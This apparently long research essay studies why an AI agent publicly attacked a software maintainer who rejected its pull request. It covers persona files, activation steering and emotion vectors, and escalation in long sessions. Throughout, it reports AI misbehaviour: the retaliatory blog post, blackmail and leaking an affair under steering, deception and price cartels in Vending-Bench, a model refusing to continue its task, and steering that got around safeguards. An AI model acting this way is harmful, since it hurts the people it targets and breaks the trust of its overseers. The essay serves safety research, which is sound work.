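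The lines missing from MJ Rathbun's file may matter as much as the lines in it. OpenClaw's older default included instructions to be careful with anything public and to ask before acting externally when in doubt. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reprints the April 2026 default, which has the same wording, so these instructions were probably current in February. MJ Rathbun's file has neither of them, and it also lacks the reminder that the agent is a guest in someone's life. The ready-made prompt instructs the agent to delete every rule that "could appear in an employee handbook", which certainly covers a rule about asking before posting in public. The restraints may have disappeared this way, without anyone deciding to remove them. MJ Rathbun may still have had the rule in the default AGENTS.md about asking before posting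 publicly.

The persona file contains no instruction to harm anyone. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it is, with none of the tricks people use to break a model's safety training. He quotes the blogger Theahura, who suspected the lines about being a god and about free speech but called the configuration "very tame". The file even includes restraints, with the phrase "Charm over cruelty" and an instruction not to be an asshole.

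### Obedience, inference or a familiar story

There are at least three ways in which this text could have led to the attack.

The simplest explanation is that the agent obeyed its persona file. The file said not to stand down and to push back, so when someone closed the pull request, the agent pushed back. On this explanation, the speaker is still the Assistant, and the lines in the file only change what the Assistant does. But the agent disobeyed the lines that bear most directly on a personal attack. This explanation therefore requires that the model gave "Don't stand down" more weight than "Don't be an asshole". That is possible, because models often follow conflicting instructions unevenly.

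If the model infers its character from the persona description, it treats each line as a clue and also behaves as that character would in ways the description doesn't mention. "Your a scientific programming God!" contains no instruction, but it suggests a character with a high opinion of itself. The instruction "Don't be an asshole" forbids attacks, but the swearing and the promise that everything else is fair game suggest a brash character with little respect for rules.

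The third explanation attributes the reply mainly to a very common plot, in which a gifted outsider offers a gift, a gatekeeper rejects it because of what the outsider is, and the outsider exposes the gatekeeper. Most of the parts of this story were in the context by the time the agent started writing. The persona file described the hero, Shambaugh's comment contained a refusal based on identity, and the agent's search of his past contributions found something that could pass for hypocrisy. The agent also had a blog where it could publish the exposé.

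Removing or changing one thing at a time would help to tell these explanations apart.

| Change | Obedience | Inference of a character | Completion of a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove "Don't stand down" | Attacks mostly stop | Attacks become rarer, and so does boasting elsewhere | Little change while the refusal still looks unjust |
| Remove the line about a god | No change, as it orders nothing | Attacks become rarer | A small drop, as the hero is less grand |
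| Remove "Don't be an asshole" | More attacks | Little change | Little change |
| Keep the file, but refuse the code for a technical fault | The agent still pushes back | Somewhat fewer attacks | Attacks mostly stop |

In the invented example, if inference is at work, removing the line with the ratio of five cuts the risk of an attack from 6.8% to about 3%, and removing the other line instead cuts it to about 3.4%. Some risk remains whichever line is removed, and adding a similar line would raise it again. Reliably detecting a drop from 6.8% to 3% would take roughly 500 runs of each version, so an operator who deletes a line and tries the agent a few times will learn almost nothing about the effect.

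The attack drew on ideas that appear nowhere in the persona file, including discrimination, a "fiefdom" and a counterattack. Obedience to the file might explain a firm reply, but not the source of these ideas. Inference and story completion can both explain it, and this case can't separate them because the character and the plot were present together. The apology doesn't help much either. It fits the familiar story of a humbled hero, but the operator may have prompted it.

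Obedience probably explains other parts of the episode well, such as the agent's habit of blogging and answering comments without asking. A model can obey one part of its instructions and treat another as a description of a character, so the episode may involve both.

### Drift away from the trained assistant

In January 2026, Anthropic described a way to measure how far a model has moved from the Assistant toward other characters. The researchers told three openly available models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester, an oracle and a ghost, and recorded the activations, which are the numbers inside the model as it processes text. They subtracted the average activations for the other characters from the average for the Assistant, and named the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

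This direction is close to the one along which the characters differ most. Consultants, analysts and evaluators lie at the Assistant's end, and ghosts, hermits and sea monsters at the other. A very similar axis exists in models before post-training, with therapists and coaches at the Assistant's end. That fits the claim that post-training selects among characters the model has already learned.

The researchers also artificially pushed the models' activations away from the Assistant's end of the axis, which made the models take on new identities more readily. Some invented a human past with years of professional experience. The models resisted attempts to make them play a role when the researchers pushed the activations toward the Assistant's end.

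Models also move along the axis without such interference. In thousands of simulated conversations, they stayed near the Assistant while helping with code and drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. Messages that pressed the model to reflect on itself, for instance by accusing it of merely performing its constraints, also predicted drift. Distance from the Assistant made harmful behaviour possible but not certain. When the researchers assigned a character in the first message and then made a harmful request, models near the Assistant's end rarely complied, while some of the characters far from it often did.

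These results give reasons to expect both stability and drift in a coding agent. Coding is the kind of work that steadies a model. But MJ Rathbun's persona file opens by denying that the agent is a chatbot, and the refusal turned a conversation about code into one about what an AI may do, which is close to the philosophical talk that caused drift. Nobody measured the agent's activations, and it is unclear where a "scientific programming God" would fall on the axis, since the phrase combines a professional role with a divine one. Anyone with an open model could check where that description falls.

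To limit drift, the researchers used activation capping. They measured the range of values along the axis during normal Assistant behaviour, then held activations at the edge of that range only when they would otherwise have left it. Capping roughly halved the rate of harmful replies to prompts that use a character to extract harmful content, without lowering scores on tests of ability. It also stopped one model from encouraging a simulated user's delusions and another from supporting talk of self-harm.

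Capping only halved harmful replies, and the tests covered conversation, without tools that act on the world. It also requires access to the model's activations, which an operator who rents a model over the internet doesn't have. A company could apply it on its own servers, but this would make the model worse at playing the characters its customers ask for. Capping also wouldn't prevent an attack written in the measured tone of an indignant professional, if that tone stays within the normal range.

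### Experiments that vary the persona

Wilson and colleagues at Columbia University have come closest to an experiment on persona files like MJ Rathbun's. They ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for agents, with about 400 sessions per agent. Four of the agents differed from a default agent only in their SOUL.md file, and all five ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

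Contrarian's persona file called disagreement a gift and consensus the place "where thinking goes to die". Contrarian used about 33 phrases of disagreement per hundred sentences, against 11 for the default agent and 3 for Oracle, a character who speaks rarely and cryptically. The rate was between 14 and 20 when the underlying model was changed but the default persona was kept, and between 5 and 7 when the operating rules in AGENTS.md were changed. The persona file therefore had the widest effect on how argumentative the agents sounded.

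The measure is crude because it counts "but" and "however" along with "I disagree". Each condition had a single agent, so chance could explain some of the differences. The prompt that started each session also instructed these agents to engage according to their SOUL.md personality, which probably made the file affect their behavior more than it would affect an agent fixing bugs.

Contrarian's file resembles MJ Rathbun's in its confidence, but its instructions on conflict differ. It includes the rule "Never personally attack" and describes a character who responds to pushback with curiosity and credits anyone who changes its mind. Such an agent might argue persistently and still accept a refusal well. Wilson and colleagues did not test this, because their study design did not include refusing the agents anything.

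Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, measured harmful actions instead of tone. They put agents with tools into realistic workplace scenarios that contained no malicious request, and a second model judged whether the agent did something harmful, such as leaking data or deceiving someone. They tested personas that all appeared harmless, using GPT-4.1 and a sample of 400 scenarios.

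| Persona | Scenarios with a harmful action |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Risk-tolerant | 25.75% |
| Risk-averse | 17% |
| Puts itself first | 21.75% |
| Puts the public first | 17% |

With 400 scenarios, the gap of almost nine points between the risk-tolerant and risk-averse personas probably isn't chance, though a gap of two or three points easily could be. Describing the agent's temperament, without instructing it to do harm, was enough to change how often it did harm. The effect is modest, since the agent took a harmful action in one scenario out of five even with no persona.

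Across the 21 models that Chen and colleagues tested, agents leaked sensitive data in 41.5% of the scenarios designed to tempt them to and deceived someone in 37%, but resorted to blackmail in only 0.3%. Blackmail differs from a hostile blog post written in retaliation, but both single out a person for harm. The result suggests that models seldom do this when nothing in the context casts that person as an opponent.

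Personas can have much larger effects in games. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had agents running on Llama 3.3 70B choose among nine places to gather food, where places with more food also had more predators. Risk-averse agents chose an average location of 3.1, neutral ones 4.5, risk-seeking ones 7.2, and agents with no persona 4.3. When playing in pairs, humans responded to what their partner had just done, but the agents showed no detectable sign of doing so. In this game, the persona affected the agents' choices far more than their partner's last move did.

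Sometimes having any persona seems to matter more than which one. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which repeats classic psychology experiments with language models, includes a task in which the model divides resources between members of two arbitrary groups. In one version, the model refused 23.8% of the time with no persona, 2.5% with an agreeable one and 1.9% with a disagreeable one. This looks more like the Assistant Axis results, where moving away from the Assistant weakens habits that belong to it. Simple obedience doesn't fit the pattern, since neither persona had to mention refusing. However, only two personas were tested, so the effect may be specific to them.

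*Is this machine playing?* (2026), which describes agents that live for 30 hours on a simulated island, reports a small test with a contrary result. When the researchers reran five of the agents without SOUL.md and with a much shorter system prompt, they saw no clear difference in the range of activities the agents took up. A persona may influence how an agent does things more than what it finds to do. If so, the setup would determine whether an agent blogs about a refusal, and the persona would affect how the post reads. However, the test can't establish this because it covered only five agents and a broad list of activities.

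In none of these persona experiments does anyone reject the agent's work. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) tested rejection, but without comparing persona files. After seven rejections, a model went on to break rules at a rate of 0.65, compared with 0.49 after seven neutral messages. The effect did not carry over to a different task, correcting arithmetic. Further training the model on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, retold in a calm tone, reduced the frustration that a judge saw in its replies to rejection. A calmer character may therefore take rejection better, though the training also included practice in finding and fixing errors.

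*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) examines harsher treatment in a game played by agents on 15 different models. Two members of an agent's own group singled it out while the rest went along. Three uneventful rounds after the mistreatment ended, the agents on all 15 models still identified against their own group. In one set of results, their favouritism toward the group recovered to 6.1 after an apology and to 9.3 after the rest of the group publicly reprimanded the culprits, compared with 2.3 when nobody responded. Mistreatment can therefore keep affecting an agent's choices while it remains in the context, and the reaction of bystanders can matter more than an apology. However, the experiment measured loyalty to a group, which an agent can lose without attacking anyone.

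## What representations of anger do to an agent's choices

The persona experiments changed the text a model reads and counted what it then did. Researchers with access to a model's activations can also look for what links a provocation to an action inside the model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026). They found directions in the activations that correspond to concepts such as anger and desperation, and showed that pushing the activations along these directions changes the model's choices. They call the directions emotion vectors and do not claim that the model feels anything.

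### How to make an emotion vector

The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, including "calm", "desperate" and "angry". For each word, Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, always with a character who has that emotion. They fed the stories back through the model and averaged its activations over each story, starting at the 50th token (a token is a word or part of one), by which point the emotion should be clear. Then they subtracted what all the emotions have in common:

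vector for anger = average activation on angry stories − average activation across all emotions

The resulting anger vector can still contain things unrelated to anger, because angry stories may also differ from others in style or setting. To reduce this, the researchers ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model and found the directions along which the model's activations varied most, taking enough to explain half the variation. They then removed the parts of the emotion vectors that lay along these directions. Their main findings also held without this step.

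An invented example with two numbers shows the arithmetic, though real activations contain thousands. Suppose the average activation is (6, 4) for angry stories and (2, 1) across all emotions, so the difference is (4, 3). If neutral transcripts differ mainly in the second number, that number probably reflects something other than emotion. Setting it to zero leaves (4, 0).

The researchers use the anger vector as a probe to measure how strongly the model's activations point towards anger at a given token. They also use it to steer the model, by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs. They state the steering strength relative to the typical size of the activations, so at a strength of 0.5 the added vector is half that size.

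### Whether the vectors track meaning

The "angry" vector makes words such as "rage" and "fury" more likely. To test whether the emotion vectors track more than vocabulary, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose coworker used the user's work to get promoted. The vectors for the suggested emotions generally became more active. The researchers also took a message about taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and changed only the dose. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

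Another test measured the model's preferences by having it choose between 64 activities in every possible pairing. The researchers used these choices to rate the activities with Elo, the rating system used in chess. Activities that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (correlation −0.74). When the researchers steered the model with this vector while it read an activity's description, that activity lost 303 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, a drop of that size would cut its chance of being chosen over an equally rated activity from 50% to about 15%.

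This is good evidence that the vectors affect choices, but the model was choosing between descriptions of tasks, whereas in the blackmail experiment it could harm someone.

### Steering and blackmail

Anthropic summarizes the results in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company, in a scenario from Anthropic's earlier research on blackmail. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers used an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which used blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios, though the released model rarely does so.

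| Change to the activations | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Blackmail in 22% of runs |
| More "desperate" | More blackmail |
| More "calm" | Less blackmail |
| Moderately more "anger" | More blackmail |
| Much more "anger" | The model tells the whole company about the affair |
| Less "nervous" | More blackmail |
| More "happy" or more "sad" | Less blackmail |

The last row comes from *Do bots feel bad?* by the philosopher Williams (2026), which quotes it from the full paper. Sadness lowered the rate too, which rules out the simple theory that unpleasant emotions make the model behave badly and pleasant ones make it behave well.

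The researchers also saw the desperation vector rise without steering. It was active while the model read the executive's pleading emails, and it spiked when the model, playing Alex, reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail. It fell when the model returned to routine emails. The summary includes no comparable record for anger, so the evidence for anger comes only from steering. That evidence shows what the model does when someone raises the anger vector, but not whether the vector rises by itself when the model faces an opponent.

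The "nervous" result suggests that hesitation can protect people. Anthropic also interprets it as if removing the hesitation emboldened the model. *Section 4b*, a set of online notes on the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Anthropic's later Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar result involving reckless action during agent tasks. The "peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors made that model deliberate less and act more destructively, while frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect.

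Calm lowered blackmail in one model, while similar representations increased recklessness in another. This may be because the two harms have different causes. Blackmail in the Alex scenario was a response to pressure, which calm might relieve, whereas a reckless agent breaks things because it doesn't stop to check. Retaliation could happen either way. An agent might attack after long, heated reasoning, in which case making it calmer would help, or it might post the attack as casually as any other blog entry, in which case it wouldn't.

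### Pressure and lashing out

Blackmail gives the executive a reason to comply only while his affair is secret. By revealing it to the whole company, the strongly steered model did him the harm it could have threatened and gave up its means of avoiding replacement.

Moderate anger made the model more willing to harm someone to achieve a goal, while strong anger produced harm that served no purpose in the scenario, which is much closer to lashing out. These two kinds of behaviour are hard to tell apart in a real incident. A researcher who counted only blackmail threats would have seen fewer of them at high levels of anger and might have concluded that the model had become safer, when it was exposing the affair outright.

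The February attack on Scott Shambaugh resembles the strong-anger result in one respect, since the agent published its accusations immediately instead of threatening to. But the post could have been an attempt at pressure, because publishing it didn't use up the agent's leverage the way revealing a secret does.

The strong-anger result may also occur because heavy steering can damage a model's output, leaving it unable to plan a threat. Making the threat requires hinting at a secret without revealing it, which takes more planning than emailing the secret to everyone. Steering equally hard with a random direction or an unrelated emotion would show how much of the effect is specific to anger.

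Stronger representations don't always lead to worse behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same set of notes on Mythos Preview, describes internal features for transgression that encouraged a forbidden action at moderate strength but triggered a refusal at high strength. The model may have treated a strong signal of wrongdoing as a reason to stop. Strong anger evidently didn't make the Sonnet snapshot stop, perhaps because angry people in stories often reveal secrets, while people who notice they are doing wrong sometimes stop.

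### Local vectors and lasting grievances

Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent activity in the emotion vectors that amounted to a mood of the Assistant, like the lingering anger that can lead a person to shout at a stranger after an argument with someone else. The vectors represent whichever emotion matters for the current text or the text about to follow. When Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions, and they may go back to tracking those of Claude's own role when the story ends.

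Earlier events still matter because a mechanism called attention lets the model use what it computed for earlier tokens as it processes each new one. In one test, a user wrote that a marriage had been going either well or badly, then described an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. During the shared description, the "happy" vector's activation stayed higher when the marriage had been going well, and the gap was large just before the reply.

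A grievance therefore probably lasts only if the model has text it can reread. If an agent writes that a reviewer is prejudiced, that sentence stays in its context and can bring back the same representations an hour later, or in a later session if the agent saves it to a memory file. This is an inference, since the experiments concerned parties and painkillers and did not involve grudges.

This conclusion could also be wrong, because the method finds an emotion only if it appears as a single direction in the activations at a given token. Hollowell (2026) points out in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* that Sofroniew and colleagues allow that a lasting state might be stored as a combination of directions, or in the cached results that attention reads from. The probes would miss a mood stored in either form, though the mood would still disappear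 when the session ended.

Another complication is that the model uses the same vectors for the user, the Assistant and invented characters. It distinguishes the current speaker's emotion from the other speaker's, but it does this in the same way whoever is speaking. If the "angry" vector becomes more active while an agent reads a reviewer's comment, the model may be representing an irritated reviewer, and the agent's reply could still be friendly. Williams argues that the vectors may therefore be closer to beliefs about what a character feels than to emotions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) also argues that they change a model's output without reorganising its attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in animals.

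As with role-play in general, retaliation would harm a reviewer just as much whether or not the agent actually felt anger. That question matters more for predicting what the agent will do. Human anger often creates a drive to act that persists until something relieves it, and there is little reason to expect the same of a representation that fades when the topic changes.

### E-STEER and anger as a mixture

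*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, April 2026) presents a method called E-STEER. Instead of using a vector for anger, E-STEER describes every emotion by its valence (how pleasant it is), arousal (how intense it is) and dominance (how much in control the person is). Psychologists usually describe anger as unpleasant, intense and fairly high in dominance. Fear is also unpleasant and intense, but low in dominance.

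To find these quantities in the open model Qwen3-8B, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the model's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. They gave the model pairs of prompts with the same task but different emotion labels, and kept the features whose activity changed most consistently. They could then turn each quantity up or down on a scale from −10 to 10 without changing the prompt. Performance varied about 71% less when they steered with randomly chosen features, so most of the effect came from the features they had selected.

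In tests with harmful requests, setting valence to −3 cut the probability of an unsafe answer by 52.7% compared with neutral, and setting arousal to −3 cut it by 21.7%. High dominance also improved safety, by an average of 68.3% at +6, though partly because the model gave more generic refusals. In the same tests on another model, gpt-oss-20b, highly excited or confident settings sometimes got around its safeguards.

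Two of the three ingredients of anger therefore made Qwen safer in these tests, which measured whether a model obeys harmful requests. This need not contradict the blackmail results, because an angry character may well refuse to help a stranger build a weapon and still attack someone who has insulted it. Williams cites a separate steering study in which representations of failure made a model refuse more requests, so refusals are a poor guide to how an agent treats an opponent.

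Sun and colleagues also built a simple agent with separate modules for planning, judging plans and carrying them out. Steering affected planning and judging much more than execution. The researchers varied valence, arousal and dominance one at a time, and the agent completed the most tasks at −3, +3 and +3 respectively, with gains over neutral of 16% to 28%. These gains are somewhat inflated because they compare neutral with the best of several settings. Together, the three best settings look like mild anger. If that combination works as well as its parts, a mildly angry agent might be better than a neutral one at researching a reviewer and assembling a case against him, though nobody has tested this.

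### Evidence from other models

Most attempts to repeat Anthropic's work concern how the emotion vectors are arranged. In Claude, the axis along which the vectors differ most correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant an emotion is, and the next axis correlates at 0.66 with ratings of how intense it is.

Hollowell repeated the procedure on a version of Gemma 2 27B without post-training, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude. The correlation was 0.72 for pleasantness and 0.67 for intensity, but Hollowell does not count the intensity result as a replication because it depended on using all 171 emotions and a late layer of the model. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 for pleasantness in two smaller models. For intensity, the peaks were between 0.41 and 0.45 with stories from one model and no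 higher than 0.21 with stories from the other.

The weakness in intensity matters because intensity is one of the main differences between anger and sadness, which are both unpleasant. A probe that measures only pleasantness could give similar readings for an agent writing a gloomy apology and one preparing an attack.

Neither replication included steering. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) steered nine small models with vectors including "hostile", and the activity of the target emotion rose as intended in every model. This shows that the technique works beyond Claude, but not that a stronger hostility signal leads to harmful decisions.

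One study, *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), did look at decisions. Its agents repeatedly drew from decks of cards, some of which pay better in the long run. In one setup, anger made Qwen2.5-7B settle on a strategy sooner but made gpt-oss-20b explore for longer. It had no significant effect on the quality of later decisions in any model. These results suggest that an angry agent might either cling to its first plan for revenge or keep looking at alternatives, depending on the model.

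### Rejection instead of replacement

In the blackmail scenario, the model faces replacement and a deadline, and it learns a secret it could use for blackmail. These conditions are absent when an agent's pull request is simply closed, so the 22% baseline blackmail rate can't be used to estimate how often rejected agents retaliate.

In one small example from Anthropic's study that is closer to a slight, a user told Claude that its last response was useless and a waste of time. Claude began its reply by thanking the user for being direct, and Sofroniew and colleagues mention criticism as a case where the model prepares a calm answer whatever the user's emotion. When a user instead asked for help keeping young, poorer customers spending, the "angry" vector was active throughout Claude's reasoning. In these examples, anger appeared when someone else was being wronged, not when the user criticised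 Claude. A persona with a cause could blur that distinction by treating a refusal as an injustice, as MJ Rathbun did when it called the closure discrimination.

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tested rejection directly by giving models puzzles, many of them impossible, and repeatedly telling them their answers were wrong. After eight turns, over 70% of conversations with Gemma 27B showed strong negative emotion in the text, compared with less than 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. But the quoted replies are full of apologies, self-criticism and giving up, and none of them threatens the user.

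They also gave Gemma something close to a persona file, which said that it was naturally calm and did not take it personally when someone questioned its work, and they added reassurance to each rejection. In three-turn conversations, its average frustration score fell from 4.3 to 2 out of 10. A description of character can therefore soften a model's response to rejection, so a proud one could plausibly harden it. The experiment doesn't show that, and the models had no way to act against anyone.

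No published study seems to have measured emotion vectors in an agent with a proud persona while someone rejects its work, but there is some reason to think the persona would matter. According to Williams, Anthropic's post-training made "spiteful" and other expressive emotions less active, so a persona that moves the model away from the Assistant might partly reverse this. Williams also reports that a related direction, which tracks the tasks a model prefers, changes with the persona. But steering along that direction worked in a 27-billion-parameter model and had no effect in a larger one.

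In the February attack, the agent read a polite, factual comment as evidence of insecurity and prejudice, which is the part that most needs explaining. People in a bad mood tend to interpret ambiguous events negatively, although Williams notes research in which anger made people's judgements more optimistic while fear made them more pessimistic. None of the three main studies Williams reviewed, including Anthropic's, tested whether emotion representations bias a model's interpretation of events. More "anger" might make an agent see hostility in a reviewer's comment, or it might only change what the agent does once it has decided the reviewer is hostile.

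## How hostile reasoning builds on itself within a long session

Scott Shambaugh closed MJ Rathbun's pull request with a short comment, and the agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words. By the last paragraph of the post, the agent's context contained far more of its own words about the refusal than Shambaugh's. A model's own sentences become part of its context, so one accusation can make another more likely even if nothing new has happened.

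### Errors that lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the effect with arithmetic. The researchers gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model looked up one or more words and added their numbers to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so a model that started from a wrong total could still be right.

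The more wrong answers the history contained, the more often the model went wrong. The largest models were almost perfect on turn 100 when their history was correct but were still vulnerable to planted errors, so the length of the conversation doesn't explain the effect. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to models learning to produce the most likely continuation, which after a long run of wrong sums is another wrong sum. They also report it in agents doing more realistic tasks, including online shopping.

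By the same reasoning, a page of accusations should continue with another accusation. That is an inference, because the experiment involved no hostility.

### Where a guess becomes a fact

The MJ Rathbun case suggests a chain of four steps.

| Step | What kind of statement it is |
|---|---|
| "He closed my request" | A record of what happened |
| "He feels threatened" | A guess about his motive |
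| "This is prejudice" | A judgement that depends on the guess |
| "It must be exposed" | A plan that depends on the judgement |

Few writers would go straight from the first line to the fourth, but each line follows fairly naturally from the one above it. A model can therefore get from a closed request to a public attack without writing an unlikely sentence.

The agent starts treating its guess as fact between the second and third steps, within a few lines of the attack passages that Shambaugh quotes. It introduces its theory with "Here's what I think actually happened". It then drops the "I think" and makes plain statements about how Shambaugh felt and why he lashed out, ending with "It's insecurity, plain and simple." The only evidence it appears to add is that he had hidden comments from other bots, which it already presents as part of the lashing out.

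In the second post, Rathbun no longer argues for the motive but assumes it. The agent disputes that such a rejection benefits the project, writing that when someone blocks a valid contribution "because they're threatened by AI", this protects only their ego. It also generalises from one reviewer to "some contributors" who will block AI submissions regardless of merit.

This chain is reconstructed from published text, which may not follow the order in which the model reasoned. The first post has "prejudice" in its subtitle, before the guess that supposedly led to that charge, so the agent may have settled on the charge first and added the psychological explanation afterwards.

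### An illustrative feedback model

A simple formula shows how much depends on the strength of this feedback. Suppose that a session consists of separate steps, each either hostile or not, and that

log-odds of a hostile next step = −4 + b × (number of earlier hostile steps).

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't, so a value of 0 means a 50% chance. The number b measures how strongly each hostile step raises the chance that the next one is hostile. All the values here are invented.

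| Earlier hostile steps | Chance that the next step is hostile, b = 1 | Chance that the next step is hostile, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 50% | 3.9% |

With b = 1, the first hostile step takes about 56 steps to appear on average. The second takes another 21, the third 8, the fourth 4 and the fifth 2. Such a session would look calm for a long time and then deteriorate quickly. With b = 0.2, the fifth hostile step still comes about 26 steps after the fourth, and an observer might never notice a pattern. The two agents are equally likely to be hostile on their first step, so a test of first replies alone couldn't tell them apart.

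A proud persona would raise the starting value. If that value is −2 instead of −4, and b is 1, the agent begins at 11.9%, as if it had already taken two hostile steps.

Some evidence supports a formula of this shape. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave small chat models up to 128 examples of an assistant answering yes-or-no questions as a certain character would, such as a narcissist or a psychopath. As the examples accumulated, the chance that the model would answer in character rose slowly, then steeply, and then levelled off. A formula that added the weight of the examples to a starting log-odds predicted held-back results with a correlation of 0.98. Steering the model's activations towards the character shifted the whole curve, much as a higher starting log-odds would.

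Their results differ from the illustrative model in that each new example counted for less than the one before. To allow for this, the number of examples N is raised to a power below one, N^(1−α). *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), which applies the same approach to models learning the structure of a network, gives the point at which the chance reaches 50%:

N* = (−starting log-odds ÷ weight of the evidence)^(1/(1−α)).

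With a starting value of −4 and a weight of 1, the tipping point is 4 steps if α = 0 and 16 steps if α = 0.5. The illustrative model therefore probably overstates how fast escalation would be. Also, Bigelow and colleagues wrote the examples into the conversation themselves, and nobody has estimated b for an agent that writes its own accusations.

### Vending-Bench and imagined wrongs

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) reports some of the most extreme examples of escalation by agents. Backlund and Petersson, who founded the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, built a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and orders stock by emailing suppliers. Another model writes the suppliers' replies. The agent was instructed to run the business but was not given a proud character to play.

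In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku looked for a delivery before it had arrived, found nothing, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent no goods. The goods were on their way, but the agent didn't check again. It emailed the supplier every day, first giving 30 days' notice of legal action and eventually giving one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50.

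It then told its assistant program to prepare a "total nuclear legal intervention", with a press release and a social media campaign. The assistant program could only do jobs such as stocking the machine and collecting cash, so no campaign followed. Between day 77 and day 124 of the dispute, the daily fee cost the agent at most $94 more, but the damages it claimed rose by about $23,600.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which on average earned more than a human player, had a run that failed in a similar way. The model expected goods too early, couldn't stock the machine, and declared the business closed. When the simulation kept charging the $2 fee, the model reported an "automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI. It refused each time the harness prompted it to continue its mission. Its refusals became stranger, and it eventually cited the laws of physics.

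These runs show that an agent can escalate against someone even when it has no proud persona and hasn't been slighted. The supplier hadn't refused Haiku anything, and a mistaken belief about a delivery was enough to start the grievance.

Haiku's emails are weaker evidence that the agent's own text drove the escalation. Haiku was also losing money every day, so its situation was getting worse, and nobody reran the simulation with its earlier emails removed. Backlund and Petersson did test whether the agents failed because their memory was full. Each agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, and the day it reached this limit barely correlated with the day sales stopped (0.167). Because the window was so short, Haiku's original mistake had probably dropped out of view while its daily emails kept repeating the accusation.

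These models are now old, and newer ones have misbehaved in more calculated ways. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page says the later version of the test gives agents real reasons to complain, including failed deliveries and adversarial suppliers. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds, while Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deception returned with Fable 5, which, among other things, falsely told a supplier that a competitor had offered a lower price.

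In a July 2026 test with three competing models, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals (Retail Systems, *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, 2026) and finished with the highest average balance, $11,182 (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). Unlike giving a supplier one second to pay, breaking a price agreement can make money. The newer models seem to keep track of their goal much better, which should make escalating grievances rarer but wouldn't prevent attacks that serve the goal.

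### Agreeing with what it has just written

An agent that has called a reviewer insecure could still change its mind later, but experiments in chat suggest that having written the accusation makes this harder.

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write essays for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him. They told it to ignore the essay and give its true view based on its broad knowledge. Its ratings still moved strongly toward the position it had argued, by more than people's views usually move in similar experiments.

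The shift was larger when the researchers told GPT-4o it was free to choose the essay's position, while mentioning that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. They had expected apparent choice to make no difference. Compared with control essays on an unrelated subject, favourable essays raised the rating by 1.24 standard deviations with apparent choice and 0.95 without. A second model scored the essays for quality, and differences in quality did not explain the gap.

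Lehr and colleagues interpret the effect of choice as a counterpart of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that leads people to change their opinions to match what they have done. They accept that a simpler process may also contribute, since favourable text in the context makes more favourable text likely. About three quarters of the shift occurred without any choice, so the simpler process could account for most of it. The rest may matter for agents whose operators let them decide. MJ Rathbun's operator sent messages such as "respond how you want", which is close to the wording that strengthened the effect in GPT-4o.

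Models don't always stick to an earlier decision, however. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's o4-mini would keep investing in a failing division of a company. The model answered prompts and had no tools. After choosing a division that then did badly, it gave that division only $4.65 million of the next $20 million. It gave slightly more, $5.18 million, when a predecessor had chosen the division, so responsibility for the mistake made it a little more willing to change course.

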